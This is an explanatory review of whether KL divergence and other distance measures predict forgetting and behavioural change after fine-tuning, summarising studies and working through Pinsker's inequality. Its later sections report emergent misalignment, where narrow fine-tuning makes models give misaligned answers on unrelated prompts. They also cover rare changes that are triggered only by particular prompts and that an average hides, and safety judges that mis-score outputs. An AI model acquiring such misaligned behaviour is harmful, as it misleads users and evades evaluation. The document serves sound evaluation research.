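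Behavioural tests measure changes in behaviour more directly than distances do. Anyone who wants to know whether fine-tuning made a model worse at arithmetic can give it an arithmetic test. But nobody can think of every test or run them all, so a distance that predicted the results of tests nobody had run would be very useful. The only way to find out whether a distance does this is to compare it with behavioural scores. Most of the research so far concerns forgetting, the loss of older abilities when a model learns something new.

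### Forgetting after SFT and reinforcement learning

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct separately on mathematics, chemistry questions and using software tools. They also trained a robot-control model to pick up a can. For each language task, they used the same prompts for SFT and GRPO, which rewarded correct answers and had no KL penalty. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the SFT examples for mathematics, and GPT-4o wrote those for chemistry. They trained dozens of models with different settings, then tested them on six benchmarks unrelated to the training tasks, covering common sense, knowledge, truthfulness, instruction following and code.

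Reinforcement learning improved the new skill and left scores on old tasks nearly unchanged. SFT reached similar scores on the new task only with substantial forgetting, most of all in mathematics. SFT on the chemistry questions had the same trade-off in models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters.

The starting model in these experiments had already been post-trained, so forward KL here means KL(starting model ‖ fine-tuned model) and doesn't include the distance from the original base model.

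The paper's explanation is that reinforcement learning trains on the model's own answers. If A and B are both correct in the three-answer example, the nearest perfectly accurate model by reverse KL keeps their old 5 to 3 ratio and is 0.22 nats away. A model that always answers A is just as accurate but 0.69 nats away, and one that always answers B is 1.20 nats away. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under idealised conditions, reinforcement learning ends at the nearest perfectly accurate model. The model that SFT produces depends on the example answers it is trained on.

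An experiment on the chemistry questions supports this. Two methods that trained the model on its own answers caused less forgetting and a smaller KL than two that trained it on other models' text. Whether the model also learned from wrong answers made little difference.

### The toy task behind the table

Comparing many possible predictors requires many training runs, so the team built a small task called ParityMNIST. A three-layer network is given a handwritten digit and must output any digit of the same parity. For a 6, the correct answers are 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8. The network first learned to do this and to classify pictures of clothing at the same time, using 500 images of each kind. The team then fine-tuned it on the digits alone and measured how much it forgot about clothing.

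Some SFT runs labelled every even digit 0 and every odd digit 1. Other SFT runs used two labels for each parity, and further runs used GRPO. Counting checkpoints saved during training, there were about 500 networks per method. The table gives R² for each measure, which is the share of the variation in forgetting that a quadratic function of that measure explains.

| Measure | R² |
|---|---|
| Forward KL | 0.96 |
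| Reverse KL | 0.93 |
| Total variation | 0.80 |
| Output probabilities, L2 distance | 0.56 |
| Weights, Fisher-weighted L2 norm | 0.58 |
| Weights, spectral norm | 0.58 |
| Weights, L1 norm | 0.34 |
| Activations, L2 distance | 0.55 |
| Activations, L1 distance | 0.52 |

Networks trained by SFT and by reinforcement learning fell on the same curve for forward KL but on different curves for the activation distances. The table has no R² for the sparsity or rank of the update, which didn't vary usefully once the team removed the effect of bfloat16 rounding.

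Another experiment on the toy task provides more than correlational evidence. The team calculated the correct labels that would keep the network as close as possible to its starting point and ran SFT on them. This network forgot even less than those trained by reinforcement learning, which suggests that the answers a network learns matter more for forgetting than the training method.

These R² values come from a small network with ten possible outputs, so KL is easy to compute exactly. For the language models, forward KL had an R² of 0.71. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the weaker fit to noise in their estimates of KL and accuracy, which is plausible but untested. They don't report the same comparison of measures for language models, so they have shown only on the toy task that forward KL predicts better than reverse KL, and that measures based on outputs predict better than those based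 on weights.

One of their own results suggests that activations may be more informative in language models. They checked whether Wikipedia paragraphs with similar activations before fine-tuning still had similar activations afterwards. On a scale where 1 means no change, a model trained by reinforcement learning scored 0.94, and an SFT model with similar accuracy on the new task scored 0.56. The SFT model also forgot more, but comparing two training methods can't show how well the measure predicts forgetting in general.

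### Tests that found a weaker link

*Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal, 2026) checked the result on models trained on documents. One collection had 5,000 invented news-style articles that contradicted the models' existing knowledge, and the other had 3,226 biomedical texts. The paper compared the KL per token on the training documents with the loss of accuracy on IFEval (instruction following) and MATH. A positive correlation means that models with a higher KL lost more accuracy.

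| Model | Documents | IFEval | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | News | +0.22 | +0.54 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Biomedical | −0.54 | +0.39 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | News | +0.51 | +0.50 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Biomedical | −0.55 | −0.40 |

Each correlation comes from only six models, so it must be above about 0.81 or below about −0.81 to be significant at the 5% level, and none of them is. The 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.50 would run from about −0.5 to 0.9. The biomedical texts also caused less forgetting on IFEval than the news did, so there was less variation to predict. These results don't confirm *RL's Razor*, but they are too imprecise to refute it.

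The same paper found a much clearer pattern in the models' losses, which tended to be larger on benchmarks where post-training had raised the score more. Across seven benchmarks, the correlation between the gain from post-training and the loss from further fine-tuning was between 0.83 and 0.98 for three models and 0.56 for the fourth. Llama's IFEval score, for example, had risen from 16% to 85% in post-training and fell to 68% after training on the news. The gain and the loss are both calculated from the tuned model's score, so an error in that score would inflate the correlation, but errors are small next to a gain of 69 points. Further fine-tuning seems to have moved these models partly back towards their base models, and measuring only the distance from the tuned model wouldn't show this.

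In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) agree that reinforcement learning forgets less than SFT because it trains on the model's own outputs, but they found only a moderate link between forgetting and forward KL. They trained two small tuned models on instructions, general knowledge or an arithmetic puzzle called Countdown, then measured the average fall in accuracy on other tasks. Each cell below gives the forward KL (the paper states no unit), followed by the fall in accuracy in percentage points.

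| Model and task | SFT on the model's own answers | SFT on a larger model's answers | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, instructions | 52.4; 6.9 | 61.1; 26.2 | 2.6; 1.6 |
| Llama 1B, knowledge | 39.3; 34.6 | 48.4; 28.9 | 4.1; 0.3 |
| Llama 1B, Countdown | 796.7; 25.3 | 1,254.7; 24.2 | 70.6; −0.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B, instructions | 25.0; 3.0 | 47.8; 6.2 | 1.5; 0.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B, knowledge | 3.0; 14.0 | 9.2; 11.9 | 0.4; 0.5 |
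| Qwen 1.5B, Countdown | 896.1; 19.5 | 846.6; 29.5 | 34.9; 0.9 |

In every row, GRPO has both the lowest KL and the least forgetting. Between the two kinds of SFT, however, the model with the higher KL forgot more in only two of the six rows. KL values from different tasks are hardly comparable. Llama trained with GRPO on Countdown had a KL of 70.6 and no forgetting, while Qwen trained with SFT on its own answers to knowledge questions had a KL of 3.0 and lost 14 points on other tasks.

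The overall correlation is 0.52, so a straight-line fit has an R² of 0.27. The four huge Countdown values strongly affect the correlation, and taking the log of KL raises it to 0.62.

*TMS* gives more support to KL. Across its models, forgetting rose steadily with the KL on prompts from the new task. But GRPO and the paper's own method are both at the low end of this trend and the ordinary SFT variants are at the high end, so much of the trend could come from the gap between those two groups.

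*Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues, 2026) reports a direct counterexample to the idea that a larger KL means more forgetting. The study trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on science questions and measured forward KL on prompts from the older tasks. The model trained by reinforcement learning had a larger KL than the SFT model but kept more of its older abilities. The comparison is confounded because the reinforcement learning run started from the SFT model, and the study covers only Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct.

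So KL separates reinforcement learning from SFT fairly well, but is much less reliable for ranking models trained in similar ways. A stronger test would be to fit the curve on models trained for one task, then use it to predict forgetting in models trained for another.

### What a small KL guarantees

These correlations are empirical, but KL also provides a mathematical guarantee. As noted in the first section, the average of a score between 0 and 1 can't change by more than the total variation, which Pinsker's inequality limits:

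change in average score ≤ total variation ≤ √(KL / 2)

The proof uses the event whose probability rises most from the base model to the tuned model. If its probability is p under the tuned model and q under the base model, the total variation is p − q. Recording only whether the event happened discards information, so the KL of that yes-or-no outcome can't exceed the full KL. With q fixed, the yes-or-no KL and its slope in p are both zero at p = q. Its second derivative is 1/(p(1 − p)), which is at least 4, so the yes-or-no KL is at least 2(p − q)². The full KL is therefore at least twice the square of the total variation, and rearranging gives the inequality.

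In the three-answer example, the event is "the response is A", which has probabilities of 0.80 and 0.50. Twice the square of the difference between them is 0.18, the yes-or-no KL is 0.193 nats, and the full reverse KL is 0.203 nats.

| KL (nats) | Largest possible change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0.002 | 3.2 points |
| 0.02 | 10 points |
| 0.2 | 32 points |
| 2 or more | 100 points (no limit) |

The inequality holds for forward and reverse KL, so a researcher can use whichever is smaller. Once both exceed 2 nats, the limit it gives is above 100 points and doesn't rule out any change. The Bretagnolle–Huber inequality always gives a limit below 100 points, but at 2 nats it still allows a change of 93 points.

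The KL over a whole response is often more than 2 nats. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) writes the limit in terms of the average KL per token multiplied by the maximum response length. With 200-token responses, guaranteeing that accuracy changes by at most 10 points would require an average KL of at most 0.0001 nats per token.

The guarantee also applies only to the prompts used to measure KL. *RL's Razor* measures KL on the new task and forgetting on other tasks, so Pinsker's inequality doesn't explain its result. Luo and colleagues argue that KL on the new task can stand in for KL on the old ones only when the tasks are similar. They trained vision-language models on five tasks in turn, including medical questions, navigation and financial charts. Reinforcement learning caused substantial forgetting. A KL penalty measured on the new task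 didn't prevent this and made the new tasks harder to learn.

Penalties on more relevant text have been better at reducing forgetting. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) reports the least forgetting with a KL penalty on past data, whether the data were real or generated by the model. *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) combined a weak KL penalty with training on text used as a substitute for the original data. This reduced forgetting more than sevenfold on average, and the models learned the new material as well as they did with ordinary fine-tuning.

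To find out whether a tuned model still behaves the same way on medical questions, a researcher should therefore measure KL on medical questions. Unlike a benchmark, this doesn't require knowing the right answers.

### How an average hides rare changes

Suppose two models have identical output distributions except on one prompt in 10,000, where the KL between them is 20 nats. The average KL is then 20/10,000, or 0.002 nats. By the table above, average accuracy can't change by more than 3.2 points, but at 20 nats the model's behaviour on the unusual prompt could be completely different. A service that answers a million prompts a day would receive about 100 such prompts daily.

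The average might not reflect the change. The 400 prompts in the earlier sampling plan would have only a 4% chance of including one such case, and reaching a 95% chance would take about 30,000 prompts. Reporting the largest KL values alongside the average helps when the sample contains a rare case. Otherwise, the researcher has to guess what might trigger the change, as Dubiński and colleagues did when they asked for answers formatted as Python strings.

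### Emergent misalignment

The opposite problem is a narrow change in training that alters behaviour widely. Training on insecure code alone can make a model misbehave on unrelated questions, an effect that Betley and colleagues called emergent misalignment. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), researchers have since produced it with incorrect advice, reinforcement learning and even harmless data.

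Fine-tuning a model on one subject can have a large effect on its responses about others. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) tested three models fine-tuned on medical, financial or sports material, using 168 prompts from outside those subjects and eight responses to each. The medical model gave misaligned responses 26.8% of the time, the financial model 34.5% and the sports model 27.3%.

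Papers on emergent misalignment usually report such rates, and KL figures for the same models are hard to find. The rates do imply a minimum, however. If the medical model's starting rate was 1%, the yes-or-no KL for a rise to 26.8% is:

0.268 × ln(0.268/0.01) + 0.732 × ln(0.732/0.99) ≈ 0.66 nats

The reverse KL over whole responses must average at least 0.66 nats on these prompts. It is probably higher, because fine-tuning also changes wording. Still, 0.66 nats is close to the maximum KL from choosing the best of four responses, a mild form of selection. A KL value that would be unremarkable after ordinary preference tuning can therefore include a serious change in safety.

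Activations can help predict which prompts will reveal misaligned behaviour. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) measured how far each test prompt was from the fine-tuning data in the base model's activations. Closer prompts tended to get more harmful answers from the fine-tuned model, with an average correlation of −0.72 between distance and harmfulness across 12 setups. For the base models' own answers, the correlation was only −0.10. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) also found that activations from before the narrow fine-tuning could predict alignment scores after it. These results suggest testing the prompts closest to the fine-tuning data first, if that data is available.

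Even a misalignment rate combines different behaviours, so *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* scores eight kinds of misalignment separately. It also compares each model with others fine-tuned on matched harmless data. Without this comparison, a researcher could blame the harmful data for a change that any fine-tuning would cause.

### When the behavioural score is wrong

Behavioural scores can test a distance measure only if they are accurate, and automatic safety scores often aren't. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four already tuned models on harmless data and gave them 1,840 unsafe requests. Some models had learned to answer multiple-choice science questions with a single letter, and often answered the unsafe requests in much the same way.

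Llama Guard, a model trained to detect harmful content, labelled many of these meaningless answers unsafe. In the versions that did best on the science questions, the share of answers it labelled unsafe rose from 27% to 49% for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and from 7% to 36% for the 8-billion-parameter one. Someone who saw only those rates would conclude that science questions had made the models dangerous.

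A model's refusal rate can also fall without its harmfulness rate rising, because the model can answer an unsafe request with harmless general information. In a 1-billion-parameter Llama model trained on general instructions, compliance with unsafe requests rose overall during training while harmfulness fell. The choice of prompts also mattered. After training on school mathematics, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model looked safer than before on one set of unsafe requests and less safe on another.

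Some fine-tuned models behave too inconsistently for a single answer to be representative. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) asked models the same questions several times. Narrowly fine-tuned models often took incompatible positions on subjects such as AI safety, whereas frontier models rarely contradicted themselves. A test with a fixed list of questions should therefore collect several responses to each one.

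Scoring errors can also make a distance look like a better predictor than it is. A model that answers everything with one letter will have a large KL divergence from its starting model. If the judge labels those answers unsafe, KL will appear to predict harm that didn't occur. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend always reporting the perplexity of the responses, since unusually high values can reveal incoherent text. *When Are Sparse Feature Interventions Actually Localized?* (2026) recommends a second judge that checks whether the response carried out the harmful request, which a one-letter answer rarely does.
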